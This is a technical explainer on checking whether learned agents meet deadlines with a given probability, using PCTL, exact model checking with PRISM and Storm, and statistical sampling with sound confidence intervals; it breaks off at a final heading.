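# Checking deadline properties of learned agents with probabilistic model checking

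## What a deadline property says about an agent

A deadline property is the claim that an agent will reach a given goal within T steps (or units of time) with probability at least p. For example, a hospital that buys a delivery robot might want it to reach the right ward within 300 moves with probability at least 0.99.

Computer scientists have long used probabilistic model checking to check claims of this kind. A program called a model checker takes a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random, along with a requirement written in a formal language, and computes the probability that the system meets the requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates some of the earliest work to the 1980s, when researchers mainly wanted to establish that randomised algorithms were correct, and surveys later applications that include Bluetooth and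 heart pacemakers. Time limits are common in these applications. One sample requirement in the paper is that the probability of a server taking more than one second to respond is at most 0.02. Researchers began applying the same methods to learned agents more recently. A learned agent's decision rule is usually encoded in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it directly.

### Agents, policies and induced chains

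The agent is the part of a system that makes decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns whatever the agent cannot change at will to the environment, so a robot's motors usually count as environment. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A rollout is one complete run from the start until the agent reaches the goal, fails or hits the time limit.

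The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, and the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking an available action a in state s. Labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states that matter. Many definitions add a reward, which the agent is trained to maximise, but Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that verification does not need it.

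"Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state description, not on the decision process. If a robot's battery level affects whether it arrives, the battery level has to be part of the state.

A policy π assigns an available action π(s) to each state s. In the neural policies that Gross checks, the network takes the features of the state as input and outputs one number per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest number. When an agent follows a policy in an MDP, it moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′). The result is a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no choices, and it is called the induced chain. The agent's probability of arriving on time is a property of this chain. Policies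 with memory also induce a Markov chain, which Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, build on pairs of an environment state and a memory state.

### Writing the deadline down

In probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, the deadline property is

P≥p [F≤T goal]

The deadline property P≥p [ F≤T goal ] means that, with probability at least p, the agent reaches a goal state within T steps. The F stands for "finally". An agent that reaches the goal early and then leaves has still met its deadline. The model checker PRISM uses nearly the same notation, typed with keyboard characters. PRISM's manual page *The P operator* gives the example P>=0.98 [ F<=7 y=4 ], which means that the variable y equals 4 within 7 time units with probability at least 0.98.

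A deadline property is true or false of a particular state. Pranger's lecture slides, *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), include an example about a small communication protocol. If the message has not yet been lost, the sender delivers it within 6 steps with probability at least 0.99. After a loss, the claim is delivery within 2 steps with probability at least 0.45. Checking a deadline property therefore requires a starting state or a set of starting states.

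The probability itself is often more useful than a yes or no, and the query P=? [F≤T goal] returns it. It can then be compared with any threshold. Gross gives the example of a policy that eventually reaches its goal with probability 0.82, which satisfies a threshold of 0.8 and violates one of 0.9. This probability describes chance inside the model, and is roughly the share of a great many rollouts that would succeed. It doesn't measure uncertainty about the number itself, which becomes important when the number is estimated from a sample.

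Checking one agent requires applying the formula to the Markov chain induced by that agent's policy. If the formula is applied to the MDP itself, before a policy has fixed the choices, PRISM checks whether the bound in P≥p holds for all policies, not just the agent's.

Arriving on time may not be enough if the robot knocks someone over on the way. The stricter form uses the "until" operator U:

P≥p [¬fail U≤T goal]

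or, in words, "with probability at least p, the agent reaches the goal within T steps and does not fail at any step before that." A robot that hits a door frame on move 4 and enters the ward on move 9 has met a plain ten-move deadline and broken this one. If every failure ends the run for good, the two formulas have the same probability, because no rollout can fail first and arrive later.

In English, "avoid collisions until the goal" could also describe a robot that avoids collisions but never reaches the goal. PCTL's U operator requires the robot to reach it. PRISM also has a "weak until" operator, W, which doesn't, so a robot that stays parked in its charging bay satisfies the weak version with probability 1.

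### Slow, fast and standing still

A small example can distinguish several questions that are easy to confuse. The example is an MDP with a start state, a goal state and a crash state. In the start state, the agent can choose "slow", "fast" or "wait". Choosing "slow" reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Choosing "fast" reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise crashes permanently. Choosing "wait" does nothing.

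An agent that always chooses "slow" is still at the start after T steps with probability 0.5ᵀ, so it arrives within T steps with probability 1 − 0.5ᵀ. An agent that always chooses "fast" has only one attempt, so it arrives in time with probability 0.8 for any deadline of at least one step.

| Question | Query | Always slow | Always fast | Always wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the goal eventually | P=? [F goal] | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
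| Expected number of steps to the goal | R=? [F goal] | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| Chance of reaching it within 1 step | P=? [F≤1 goal] | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chance of reaching it within 2 steps | P=? [F≤2 goal] | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chance of reaching it within 3 steps | P=? [F≤3 goal] | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chance of not crashing within T steps | P=? [G≤T ¬crash] | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

An agent that always chooses "slow" eventually succeeds with probability 1, but that is of little use when time is short. With a threshold of 0.99, this agent fails a six-step deadline (0.984) and meets a seven-step one (0.992). Which agent is better also depends on the deadline. The "fast" agent is better for deadlines of one or two steps, and the "slow" agent is better for deadlines of three or more.

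"Fast" takes exactly one step when it succeeds, but its expected time is infinite. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* defines the expected time to reach a goal as infinite whenever the probability of reaching it is below 1. This convention is reasonable, since a crashed agent never arrives, but it gives "fast" the same expected time as an agent that never moves.

The option with the lowest expected time may not be the one most likely to meet a deadline, even when every option eventually reaches the goal. Randour and colleagues describe an employee who can drive, cycle or take the train to work. Driving has the lowest expected time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. The train arrives within 37 minutes with probability 0.9, and if it is late, it arrives within another three minutes with probability 0.9. It therefore meets a 40-minute deadline with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9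 = 0.99. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes, so it never meets that deadline. An employee who must arrive within 40 minutes on 95% of days can rely on the train, although the car is quicker on average.

The last row of the table is a safety property. G stands for "globally", so G≤T ¬crash means that the agent stays out of the crash state for the first T steps. Pranger notes that, without a time limit, staying safe is the complement of reaching a bad state. The same is true with a limit, so the chance of no crash within T steps is 1 minus the chance of a crash within T steps. A model checker can therefore treat both failure by T and success by T as time-bounded reachability, with different target states. However, the waiting agent has a perfect safety score for every T and misses every deadline, so showing that a controller avoids failure for 100 steps does not show that it gets anything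 done.

All three agents in the table repeat one action, but switching actions can improve the chance of meeting a deadline. With two steps left, an agent can try "slow" first and then "fast" if it is still at the start. It arrives on time with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.75 for always choosing "slow" and 0.8 for always choosing "fast". Because the best action in the start state depends on the number of steps left, a policy based only on the current state can't follow this strategy unless the state includes that number. Eventual arrival doesn't require this information, since always choosing "slow" is optimal.

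These questions also need separate answers in models of a realistic size. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the model checker Storm, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) analyse a children's board game in which the players must pick sixteen pieces of fruit, at most one per round, before a raven reaches the orchard. The model has around 22,500 states. With the best choices the players eventually win with probability 0.6314, and a game lasts between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds on average, depending on how they choose. The tutorial also computes the best chance of winning within k rounds, for every k from 0 to 40. The probability of eventually winning and the average game length don't show that this chance is zero for any k below 16, because the players need at least sixteen rounds to pick all the fruit.

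### What counts as a step

T counts transitions of the model, and whoever builds the model decides what a transition represents. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, steps need not be fixed intervals of real time and can be successive stages of decision making. If a robot controller issues 20 commands a second and each step is one command, T = 200 means ten seconds. For a language-model agent, the natural step may be a tool call, meaning one request to a search engine, a code interpreter or some other program, and 200 calls could take minutes or most of a day. In continuous-time models, PRISM applies the bound to elapsed time, so the limit need not be a whole number and could be 6.5 time units.

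Even in the board game, a step bound can set the wrong deadline. Each round takes two transitions, one for the throw of the die and one for the move that follows, so a plain F≤20 would cover only ten rounds. Volk and colleagues count the throws and put the bound on that counter.

For agents that think before they act, the choice of unit can change which agent is better. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models and faster, more specialised decision models on six types of computer game, once with the game paused during each response and once with it running. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that needed about 19 seconds per response, beat the decision model Jev, which needed about half a second, in five of the six game types when the game was paused. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. These scores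 measure progress in the game, not the probability of meeting a deadline, but the same response delay can also make an agent miss a deadline. In one game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model saw the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to respond and the game advanced every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had already moved when the turn took effect, and the turn was fatal.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) attributes such failures to training in environments that wait for the agent to act, and proposes *real-time* training as one remedy. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) uses another unit and measures time in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one after another, so that results do not depend on the hardware. Converting a token limit to seconds requires knowing how fast the model runs. Whatever the unit, each transition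 has to include everything the environment does during it. Otherwise, the computed probability does not apply to an environment that keeps changing between the agent's decisions.

### Ways of checking

Some tools check a neural network without considering the environment. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification, which establishes whether a policy can pick an unsafe action in a given state or nearby states. These tools are the most mature in the field, but a deadline depends on the whole rollout, and a policy that passes the check at every step can still go wrong because small errors add up.

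Researchers have four main ways to check a deadline property, all of which consider the policy and the environment together. In exact computation, a model checker builds the induced chain and calculates the probability numerically, working backward from the deadline. Sampling, or statistical model checking, involves running the agent many times and estimating the probability from the share of rollouts that meet the deadline, with a bound on the estimate's likely error. Abstraction groups the states, which may be infinite in number, into a finite model that yields bounds on the true probability. A certificate function assigns a number to every state, and if those numbers satisfy certain inequalities throughout the state space, they establish a bound on the probability without requiring its exact value to be computed.

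## From the 1990s: computing the probability exactly

In the early 1990s Hansson and Jonsson developed PCTL, a logic for stating deadline properties in a form that a computer can check. The journal version of their paper, *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability*, came out in 1994. One of their examples requires a service to follow a request within two seconds with probability at least 98%. PCTL extends CTL, an older logic that can express that every run of a system reaches some state, or that at least one run does. PCTL replaces "every" and "at least one" with a probability and adds a limit on the number of steps.

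They also gave algorithms for Markov chains, which evaluate a formula from its innermost parts outward. For the service example, the checker first marks every state from which service arrives in time with probability at least 0.98. It then tests whether every reachable state with a new request is marked. Kwiatkowska and colleagues credit Bianco and de Alfaro (1995) with extending PCTL to MDPs, and PRISM's *Property specification* still cites both papers for the precise meaning of the logic.

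Tools followed within a few years. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024) write in *PRISM* that work on their model checker began in 1998 and that it was first released publicly in 2001. They count more than 850 papers connected with it, and its developers released PRISM 4.11 in October 2026. A group that began in Aachen released Storm as open-source software in 2017, after five years of development. In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) illustrate the most basic kind of query by checking whether a system reaches a target within 20 steps with probability at least 0.9, which is a deadline property. They name PRISM and mcsta, the Modest Toolset's model checker, among Storm's main competitors.

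### Working back from the deadline

Once a policy has fixed every choice, what remains is a Markov chain with transition probabilities P(s, s′). Let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from state s within k more steps. With no steps left, only an agent already at the goal has succeeded:

x₀(s) = 1 if s is a goal state, otherwise 0

With k steps left, the goal states keep the value 1, and every other state gets the average over its successors, weighted by their probabilities:

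xₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all successors s′

The second line is correct because the chain is Markov, so after one step the probability depends only on the new state s′ and the k − 1 remaining steps.

Suppose a robot has to make two moves along a corridor to reach a ward. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise someone is in the way and the robot stays put. The recursion fills in this table from left to right:

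| Steps left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the ward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One move away | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Two moves away | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.972 | 0.9963 |

The entry 0.972, for example, is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81. A robot that starts two moves away fails the 0.99 probability requirement for a three-step deadline but satisfies it for a four-step deadline.

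The stricter property also requires that the agent not fail on the way, so the checker keeps the value of every failure state at 0 throughout. Pranger gets the same effect by making goal and failure states absorbing, so the chain never leaves them. Each pass then multiplies the transition matrix by a column of numbers once.

Each pass uses every transition once, so a deadline of T steps takes about T multiplications per transition. For a chain with a million transitions and a deadline of 300 steps, that is 300 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in seconds. The checker needs to keep only the current column and the previous one. The final column gives the probability for every starting state, and the earlier columns give the probabilities for every shorter deadline.

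Very long deadlines take longer to check, since a million steps take a million passes. Squaring the matrix 20 times covers 1,048,576 steps, but most of the zeros tend to become nonzero along the way. With 10,000 states, a full matrix has 100 million entries, so this shortcut suits only small models.

### Why a deadline makes the answer easier to trust

After T passes, the result is the exact probability, apart from rounding. Rounding errors stay small because each pass only averages numbers between 0 and 1, and Storm, by Hensel and colleagues, can also use exact fractions to avoid rounding entirely. The result is accurate only if the model is. If the robot's attempts actually succeed 85% of the time, the table above is wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

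Without a deadline, the same passes only approach the answer, so the checker needs a stopping rule. This method is called value iteration, and the simple version that Pranger teaches stops when no value changes by more than some small ε in one pass.

That test can stop far from the correct answer. Suppose that at each step an agent reaches the goal with probability one in ten million, fails with the same probability, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its chance of eventually reaching the goal is 0.5. The first pass changes the state's value from 0 to 0.0000001, and with ε = 0.000001 the test stops there. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, note that until about a decade ago standard value iteration in popular model checkers had no sound stopping test. Computing an upper bound alongside the lower one, and stopping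 when the two are close, fixes this. A deadline of 300 steps avoids the problem because the checker has the correct answer, about 0.00003, after 300 passes.

### The best and worst that any policy can do

For an MDP whose choices are still open, the recursion needs one change. In each state the checker computes the weighted average for every available action and keeps the largest:

xₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′)

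This gives the highest probability any policy can achieve, which PRISM returns for the query Pmax=? [F≤T goal]. Taking the smallest average instead gives Pmin, the lowest probability under any policy. If Pmin is at least p, every policy for that model meets the deadline property, including a neural network that nobody has inspected. This test is demanding because one bad option is enough to fail it. In the slow/fast example, Pmin is 0 because a policy may wait forever.

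The maximum is more informative there:

| Steps left | Highest probability | Best action now | Best result from always repeating one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | fast | 0.8 (fast) |
| 2 | 0.9 | slow | 0.8 (fast) |
| 3 | 0.95 | slow | 0.875 (slow) |
| 4 | 0.975 | slow | 0.9375 (slow) |

The two-step value is the 0.9 from trying "slow" first and then "fast". With three steps left, "slow" gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The best policy therefore chooses "slow" until the last step and then "fast". Crashing on the last step is no worse than staying at the start, because the agent misses the deadline either way.

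If the agent may not wait, the worst choice also depends on the time left, but in the opposite way. The worst policy chooses "fast" when three or more steps are left, which removes the chance to try again, and "slow" when one or two are left. The lowest probabilities for one, two and three steps are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8.

This dependence on time comes from the deadline. Without a deadline, some optimal policy for reaching a goal in a finite MDP depends only on the current state, as *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) notes. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) notes that the best policy for reaching a goal within a step bound may need memory, but it need not be random if each state has finitely many actions.

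Similar reasoning applies when actions take different amounts of time. If one tool call takes 2 seconds and another takes 30, a deadline in seconds limits the total time of all actions, and the best policy may depend on how much time the agent has already used. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* covers such cases with policies that track the running total.

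### Learned policies that can't see the clock

Many learned policies receive the state of the environment but not the time remaining, so in the start state they must choose the same way on the first step as on the last. With three steps available, such a policy arrives with probability at most 0.875 if it always chooses the same action, compared with 0.95 for a policy that also receives the time remaining. Choosing at random barely helps. The best mixture picks "slow" about 92% of the time and arrives with probability 0.876.

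*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats this as a problem of partial observation. States that differ only in the time remaining look identical to the agent, and the end of an episode looks like a random event that could happen anywhere. To fix this, the paper adds the number of steps remaining, T − t, to the agent's observations.

A model checker can help diagnose a missed deadline. Suppose the robot must arrive within three steps with probability at least 0.9. In the chain induced by the learned policy, this probability is 0.875, so the policy fails, but Pmax is 0.95, so some policy meets the requirement. Retraining the agent with a clock might fix it. If the required probability were 0.96, no amount of training would be enough, and the designers would have to change the deadline, the threshold or the robot.

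In a tool that requires one fixed transition matrix, the clock becomes another variable, so each environment state turns into T + 1 states. With 10,000 environment states and a deadline of 300 steps, the model grows to 3.01 million states. A custom implementation of the recursion can avoid the extra memory, because pass k can use the actions that the policy picks with k steps left. It still has to run the network up to 3 million times, compared with 10,000 times for a policy without a clock.

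The model's states must also include the policy's inputs. If the policy receives the time remaining but the model omits it, a single model state represents situations in which the agent acts differently, and the computed probability may be wrong.

### The shortest deadline an agent can meet

Often the threshold p is fixed and the deadline can be chosen. A hospital might require a robot to deliver on time with probability 0.99 and want to know how long the staff should allow for a delivery. The answer is a deadline quantile, the smallest T for which the probability of arriving within T steps is at least p.

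Since allowing more time never lowers this probability, the checker can run the recursion and stop at the first pass in which the starting state's probability reaches p. For p = 0.99, the corridor robot needs 4 steps. In the slow/fast example, always choosing "slow" needs 7, and the best policy needs 6. Always choosing "fast" has no quantile at this level, because its probability never rises above 0.8.

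That last case brings back the stopping problem. If the probability never reaches p, the passes go on forever, so the checker needs either an upper limit on T or a sound bound on the probability of eventual arrival. Even if the eventual probability equals p, there may be no finite deadline that achieves it. For example, an agent that always chooses "slow" eventually arrives with probability 1, but its probability of arriving by any finite deadline is less than 1.

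PRISM users can find a quantile with an "experiment", which repeats a query for a range of deadlines and plots the results. If each query starts from scratch, trying every deadline from 1 to 300 takes 45,150 passes, while a single run of 300 passes gives the same answers. Binary search over the deadlines is a simple compromise.

### Deadlines in continuous time

Systems with no natural time step can be modelled as continuous-time Markov chains, in which the time spent in each state follows an exponential distribution. Continuous stochastic logic (CSL), proposed in the late 1990s, is the counterpart of PCTL for these chains. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe uses of CSL in computer networks and biology. One of their sample queries is the probability that more than 10% of a population is infected within two weeks.

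The standard calculation reuses the step-by-step recursion. The checker picks a rate q at least as high as the fastest rate at which the chain leaves any state, and treats the process as a series of jumps at rate q, some of which lead back to the same state. The number of jumps in time t then follows a Poisson distribution with mean qt. The probability of arriving by time t is the average of x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with each xₖ weighted by the probability of exactly k jumps.

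The sum is infinite, but the checker can cut it off with a known error. With 2 jumps a second and a deadline of 10 seconds, the mean is 20 jumps, and ignoring the terms beyond 50 jumps changes the answer by less than one part in a hundred million.

An agent that can also choose its actions needs a richer model. Hensel and colleagues give the example of assigning jobs with random durations to several processors so as to maximise the probability of finishing within a time limit.

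### State explosion

The recursion takes little computation per transition, but the number of states grows very quickly as variables are added. Suppose a delivery robot moves on a floor divided into 100 × 100 squares. It can face four ways, its battery has 101 levels, and it is either carrying a parcel or not. That gives 10,000 × 4 × 101 × 2 = 8.08 million states. Adding a clock for a 300-step deadline raises the total to about 2.4 billion.

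Without the clock, adding one person who can stand on any square multiplies the 8.08 million states by 10,000, to 80.8 billion. At eight bytes per number, storing one probability for each state would take about 650 gigabytes, before counting the transitions. This growth is called state explosion. Brázdil and colleagues say that ordinary value iteration runs out of time or memory on models with more than a few million states.

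Models with a regular structure can be much larger. Symbolic model checkers store the transitions in decision diagrams, which keep only one copy of a repeated pattern. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of the Bluetooth protocol that analysed Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states in this way. A neural policy can break this regularity, since it may pick different actions in neighbouring states for no obvious reason. The policy can also make the model smaller, because a checker can leave out every state that the policy never visits.

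## From 2002: estimating the probability from sampled runs

A simulator can run the delivery robot through a building without storing the 80.8 billion states in the last example. In 2002, Younes and Simmons used simulation to check timed properties in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, an approach researchers now call statistical model checking. It needs only a program that generates independent rollouts from the same starting point, so the environment doesn't have to be Markov, and the policy can be a neural network with a memory. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* describes a simulator that works directly from a model's written description, without building the full set of states.

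*Probabilistic plan verification through acceptance sampling* (Younes and Musliner, 2002) applied the idea to plans that a program had generated with heuristics. Its method, acceptance sampling, comes from factory quality control, where an inspector tests a sample and then accepts or rejects the whole batch.

A deadline makes each rollout easy to judge, because after at most T steps the agent has either reached the goal or missed the deadline. The simulator can stop sooner if the agent arrives or fails permanently. Without a time limit, a robot that hasn't arrived after 10,000 steps might still arrive later, so Younes and Simmons left such properties out of their logic. A rollout can be counted as a failure only once the robot has entered a set of states that it can't leave and that contains no goal. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for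 Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that detecting such a set can require storing as many states as the model has.

*Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) compared sampling with exact computation on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours at a round table share forks. The property was that if a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher eventually eats. Their tool, APMC, sampled only runs of limited length, so it estimated the probability that someone eats within the limit.

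| Philosophers | States | Step limit in APMC | APMC | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64,858 | 23 | 56 s | 0.87 s |
| 15 | 2.73 × 10¹⁴ | 42 | 242 s | 64 s |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 55 | 531 s | 2,470 s |
| 30 | not computed | 65 | 823 s | out of memory |
| 100 | not computed | 148 | 8,364 s | out of memory |

PRISM was faster on the smaller models, and its answers had no sampling error. APMC kept only one rollout in memory at a time, so it could handle models on which PRISM ran out of memory. Unlike the exact recursion, a batch of rollouts also gives the probability only for the starting state, or mix of starting states, that the simulator used.

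### How many rollouts are enough

Let p be the true probability of meeting the deadline, and let p̂ be the share of n rollouts that meet it. Okamoto proved in 1959 that p̂ is unlikely to be much too high:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

To see why, let Xᵢ be 1 if rollout i succeeds and 0 otherwise. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality bounds the left side by e^(−tnε) times the average of e^(t·Σ(Xᵢ − p)). Because the rollouts are independent, that average is a product of n factors, and each factor is at most e^(t²/8). Setting t = 4ε makes the total exponent −4nε² + 2nε² = −2nε².

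The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be at most δ gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a half-width of ε = 0.01 and an error probability of δ = 0.05, n is 18,445. Hoeffding later proved a more general inequality, so many papers use his name for this bound.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. With a deadline of 300 steps, 18,445 rollouts take at most 5.5 million simulated steps, whether the model has a thousand states or 80.8 billion. Halving ε to get a more precise estimate quadruples the number of rollouts, but raising the confidence has much less effect. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in ten billion, the value that Hérault and colleagues used, raises n only to 118,595. Their own formula gives about 949,000 because it uses a looser inequality.

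The 95% describes the procedure. If many teams each ran 18,445 rollouts and reported p̂ ± 0.01, on average at least 95% of them would report an interval that contains the true value. A team can't tell from its own results whether its interval is one of those.

### When almost every rollout succeeds

Okamoto's bound must hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where results vary most. The probabilities required for deadlines are usually close to 1, where results vary much less. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, accounts for this by using the exact binomial distribution. After k successes in n rollouts, its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more successes would have probability δ/2. Its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would have probability δ/2.

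The calculation is simplest when no rollout misses the deadline. A policy with success probability 0.99 succeeds in all of 299 rollouts with probability 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, and a worse policy is even less likely to do so. Therefore 299 successes in 299 rollouts support the claim "at least 0.99" with 95% confidence. This calculation assigns all of δ to the lower limit, because it doesn't matter if the policy is better than claimed. The two-sided interval requires 368 successes. With Okamoto's bound, even the one-sided claim would require 14,979.

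A few misses don't rule out the claim, but they raise the number of rollouts needed to 473 with one miss, or 628 with two. Before starting, the tester has to choose how many misses to allow.

According to Budde and colleagues, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval with a half-width of 0.01 needs 9,701 rollouts in the worst case, when half of them succeed. That is little more than half of Okamoto's 18,445. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) proved in *What Are the Odds?* that an even split always gives the widest interval, so a tester can calculate a sufficient number of rollouts before running any. If the policy succeeds in 99% of 18,445 rollouts, the interval is much narrower than planned, with a half-width of about 0.0015.

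### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A few rollouts are often enough to show that a policy is very good or very bad. Younes and Simmons therefore used a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, which checks after every rollout whether to continue. The user chooses two probabilities, such as 0.95 and 0.90. The test should accept a policy that meets the deadline with probability 0.95 or more, and reject one that meets it with probability 0.90 or less. The user also chooses α, the acceptable chance of rejecting a good policy, and β, the acceptable chance of accepting a bad one, both 5% in this example.

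After m rollouts with d successes, the checker computes how much likelier these results are at 0.90 than at 0.95:

R = (0.90ᵈ × 0.10ᵐ⁻ᵈ) / (0.95ᵈ × 0.05ᵐ⁻ᵈ)

Each success multiplies R by about 0.947, and each miss doubles it. The checker accepts the policy once R is at most β/(1 − α) = 1/19, rejects it once R is at least (1 − β)/α = 19, and otherwise runs another rollout. If the first 55 rollouts all succeed, R falls to 0.051, just below 1/19, and the checker accepts the policy. If the first five all miss, it rejects the policy. With one miss, the policy needs 68 successes in total instead of 55 to be accepted.

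Checking the results after every rollout does not invalidate this test's error bound. Every sequence of results that leads to acceptance is at least 19 times as likely under a 0.95 policy as under a 0.90 policy. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 for the 0.95 policy, so the 0.90 policy has at most a 1 in 19 chance of acceptance, no matter when the test stops. That is 5.3%, slightly above the intended 5% because Wald's thresholds are approximate.

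On average, the test needs a little over 60 rollouts for a policy that meets the deadline 99% of the time, and about 160 for one that meets it 95% of the time. A test with a fixed number of rollouts and the same error rates would need around 300 in both cases. Policies that meet the deadline between 90% and 95% of the time need the most rollouts, averaging more than 200 near the middle of that range. The test has no maximum number of rollouts unless the user sets one.

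Wald's test does not limit the chance of a wrong answer for policies in that middle range, which Younes and Simmons call the indifference region. A user who chooses 0.90 and 0.95 accepts either answer for a policy between them. A hospital that requires 0.99 can set the whole region above that, for example from 0.99 to 0.995. A policy below 0.99 then has only about a 5% chance of passing, but passing without a failure takes 585 successful runs. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* (Younes, 2006) introduced a test that also limits the chance of a wrong answer inside the region, by sometimes reporting "undecided".

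### Intervals that are wrong too often

A method for computing intervals is sound if, whatever the true p, the interval contains it with probability at least 1 − δ. The textbook normal interval fails this test. At 95% confidence it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If all rollouts succeed, p̂ is 1 and the normal interval shrinks to a single point, which implies that the agent never misses its deadline. A policy with p = 0.99 has a 37% chance of succeeding in all of 100 rollouts. For this policy, the interval therefore overstates the probability of success at least 37% of the time, although it should be wrong only 5% of the time.

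Several refinements, including the Wilson score interval, reach 95% only on average over all values of p, so they can fall short for the particular p of the policy being tested. Wilson's interval with a continuity correction comes much closer to reaching 95% for every p. Meggendorfer and colleagues counted it as sound, but the 2024 paper by Budde and colleagues, whose authors include the same three people, classes it as unsound because it can fall slightly short at high confidence levels when p is near 0 or 1.

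A sound interval can also become unsound if the tester checks the results repeatedly. Suppose a tester plans to accept a policy if 299 rollouts produce no misses, but sees one miss, continues to 473 rollouts, and accepts the policy if there are no more. Each rule, no misses in 299 or at most one in 473, has an error rate below 5% on its own. Together they accept a policy whose true probability of meeting the deadline is just under 0.99 with probability 7.6%, because the policy gets two chances to pass.

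The same problem affects a common stopping rule, often named after Chow and Robbins, in which the program computes an interval after every rollout and stops when the interval's half-width falls below ε. Intervals for proportions are narrower when p̂ is near 0 or 1, so the program tends to stop when p̂ is, by chance, too close to 0 or 1. Using Clopper–Pearson intervals doesn't fix this.

Budde and colleagues measured the effect on 44 benchmark problems with a nominal confidence of 95%. The problems involved estimating expected rewards, not probabilities of meeting a deadline. The stopping rule's intervals contained the reference value significantly less than 95% of the time on 16 problems, and only 72.3% of the time on the worst one. With a fixed 1,000 rollouts, normal intervals fell significantly short of 95% on 10 problems, and their lowest coverage was 90.8%.

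A tester can soundly save rollouts in several ways. One is to use part of δ for a rough first estimate, then compute how many more rollouts the worst case within that estimate requires. Another is to check the results only at planned stages and divide δ among them. For example, a tester could check after 1,000 rollouts with an error probability of δ/2, after 4,000 with δ/4, after 9,000 with δ/8, and so on. The total chance of error stays below δ however many stages there are. With Okamoto's bound at each stage, reaching a half-width of 0.01 takes 49,000 rollouts instead of 18,445, so stages save rollouts only with a method that can finish early.

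### What the tools do

Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers. For probabilities with a fixed number of rollouts, five of eight tools used a sound method, and three of those five used Okamoto's inefficient bound. When the user asks for a given half-width and the tool chooses the number of rollouts, only two of ten were sound, and both used Okamoto's bound. The defaults of five of these tools show the range:

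| Tool | Fixed number of rollouts | Fixed half-width |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM 4.8.1 | Student's t (unsound) | Student's t after every rollout (unsound) |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Clopper–Pearson after every rollout (unsound) |
| COSMOS | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Chow–Robbins (unsound) |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | not offered | Chen's method (no errors found, but no full proof) |

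These are only defaults. PRISM offers four statistical methods, including Okamoto's bound and Wald's test, so its users can choose a sound one.

For probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the user specifies a half-width, the tool should compute the number of rollouts, n, in advance from the worst case. With 90% confidence and a half-width of 0.05, this takes 290 rollouts, compared with 600 under Okamoto's bound. They advise against using Okamoto's bound to estimate probabilities because it is correct but wasteful. They added the sound methods to their tool modes, part of the Modest Toolset.

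### Every deadline at once

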